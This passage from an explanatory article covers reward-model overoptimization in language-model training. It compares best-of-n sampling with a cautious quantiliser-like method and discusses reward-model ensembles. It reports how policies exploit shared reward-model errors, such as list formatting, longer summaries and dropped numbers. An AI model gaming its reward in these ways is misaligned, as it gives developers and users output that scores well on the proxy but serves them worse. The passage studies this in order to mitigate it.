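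Their alternative lets the degree of caution, β, be set independently of the number of draws. It first uses a batch of answers to find a cut-off score λ for which (score − λ)/β, with negative values counted as zero, averages 1. It then draws fresh answers and accepts each with a probability proportional to its own value of that quantity, so an answer scoring at or below the cut-off is never accepted.

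Suppose the batch contains four answers scoring 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.0, and β is 0.2. The cut-off is then 0.4. If these four scores are equally common among fresh answers, the method returns an answer scoring 1.0 three-quarters of the time and one scoring 0.6 otherwise. A larger β would spread the choice more evenly.

The cautious method helps when the highest score is a rare error. Suppose 9,999 answers in 10,000 deserve their score of 0.5, and the remaining one is nonsense that scores 1. Best-of-10,000 returns the nonsense 63% of the time, and best-of-100,000 almost always does. With β at 0.2, the cautious method returns it about once in 3,000 attempts, however many answers it draws. The drawback is that the method would return the rare answer just as seldom if it were brilliant.

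Huang and colleagues prove that for a fixed β, performance never drops below a set floor as the number of draws grows. With the right β, the guarantee is as good as any method's can be, up to a constant factor. The method's loss shrinks in proportion to ε, while the loss of a perfectly tuned best-of-n shrinks only as ε^(2/3) in general. Making the reward model a thousand times more accurate would lower the guaranteed limit on loss by a factor of 1,000 for this method and 100 for best-of-n. A well-tuned best-of-n does about as well when the original policy already gives every good answer reasonably often.

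On a set of school maths problems, best-of-n's accuracy rose and then fell as n increased, while the cautious method's accuracy levelled off. But the ideal β depends on ε and on how often the original policy gives good answers, and a developer may not know either.

### Several reward models

Another approach is to make the proxy harder to exploit without changing the optimiser. If several reward models make different mistakes, an answer that exploits one model's mistakes should score badly with the others.

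In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data, starting from the same pre-trained network but with different random seeds. They compared three ways of combining the scores: taking the average, taking the lowest, and subtracting a penalty for disagreement from the average.

With best-of-n sampling from up to 12,500 answers, the ensembles achieved up to about 30% higher gold reward than single models did on average. When a quarter of the training labels were wrong, the advantage grew to as much as 75%. Using the ensemble's lowest score or penalising disagreement among its models prevented any over-optimisation. Using the plain average still led to over-optimisation with the noisy labels, because one model with a large enough error can raise the average.

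In reinforcement learning, the two cautious methods needed a small KL penalty, with a strength of 0.01, to prevent over-optimisation. A single reward model with noisy labels needed a strength of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final gold reward. The ensemble therefore sacrificed less of the potential gain here, but it required training and running five reward models. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes designs that need less computation, such as several scoring heads on one shared network, or one model made by averaging the parameters of several.

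Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less optimistic conclusion using real human preferences. They pre-trained five networks from scratch and made five reward models from each. Reward models of the same size were about equally accurate on ordinary data, but when two from different networks scored the same 16 answers, they ranked different answers first more than half the time. When a single reward model was used to choose summaries, a larger reward model rated the chosen summary above one from the original policy in 85.3% of cases. This rose to 87.3% with an ensemble from one network and to 90% with an ensemble from all five.

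Even the more varied ensemble missed some errors. When the researchers trained an assistant to be helpful, the share of its answers in list form rose to about 50%, compared with 8% in the human preference data. Summaries doubled in length, and models trained for factual accuracy dropped numbers from their summaries, presumably because a vague sentence is harder to get wrong. Every reward model in the ensemble favoured these habits, so they didn't disagree and there was nothing to penalise. Taking the median score wouldn't help either, because the errors aren't independent.

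Both sets of experiments used small policies. Coste and colleagues used one with 1.4 billion parameters, and Eisenstein and colleagues used summarisers with 770 million. A larger policy might find more of the faults that reward models share, although Gao and colleagues saw no sign of this between the two policy sizes they compared.

### When competitors don't stop

A serious objection to all these limits is that whoever adopts them loses out to competitors who don't. Suppose two schools compete for pupils on their test scores, and both give three hours of drill a week. Both score 68 on the drill curve. If one moves to eight hours, it scores 98 and attracts the other's pupils, so the other has to follow. They tie again at 98, but learning has fallen from 59 to 34, and neither school could have prevented this by limiting only its own drill.

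One reply is that stopping early is often in the optimiser's own interest. A company that keeps training its chatbot after its quality has peaked ends up with a worse product, and customers who can tell will leave. The objection therefore applies mainly where customers, investors or voters judge by the proxy, as parents do when they judge schools by test scores, or where the harm falls on somebody else.

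In those cases the obvious answer is a limit that binds everyone. Many of Sohl-Dickstein's examples are limits of this kind, such as caps on campaign spending and a halt to all trading when share prices swing too wildly. A legal maximum of three hours of drill would leave the two schools tied and their pupils better taught. However, inspectors would have to count the hours, and schools could rename drill as revision, so the counted hours would become a new proxy. Sohl-Dickstein also worries that societies will become less able to act together in this way as over-optimisation damages their institutions.

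Competition does less to discourage remedies that improve the product. A company might well pay for five reward models if they make its chatbot's answers better. It has much less reason to adopt a quantiliser, because it would be giving up its own gains to prevent harm that might have fallen on other people.
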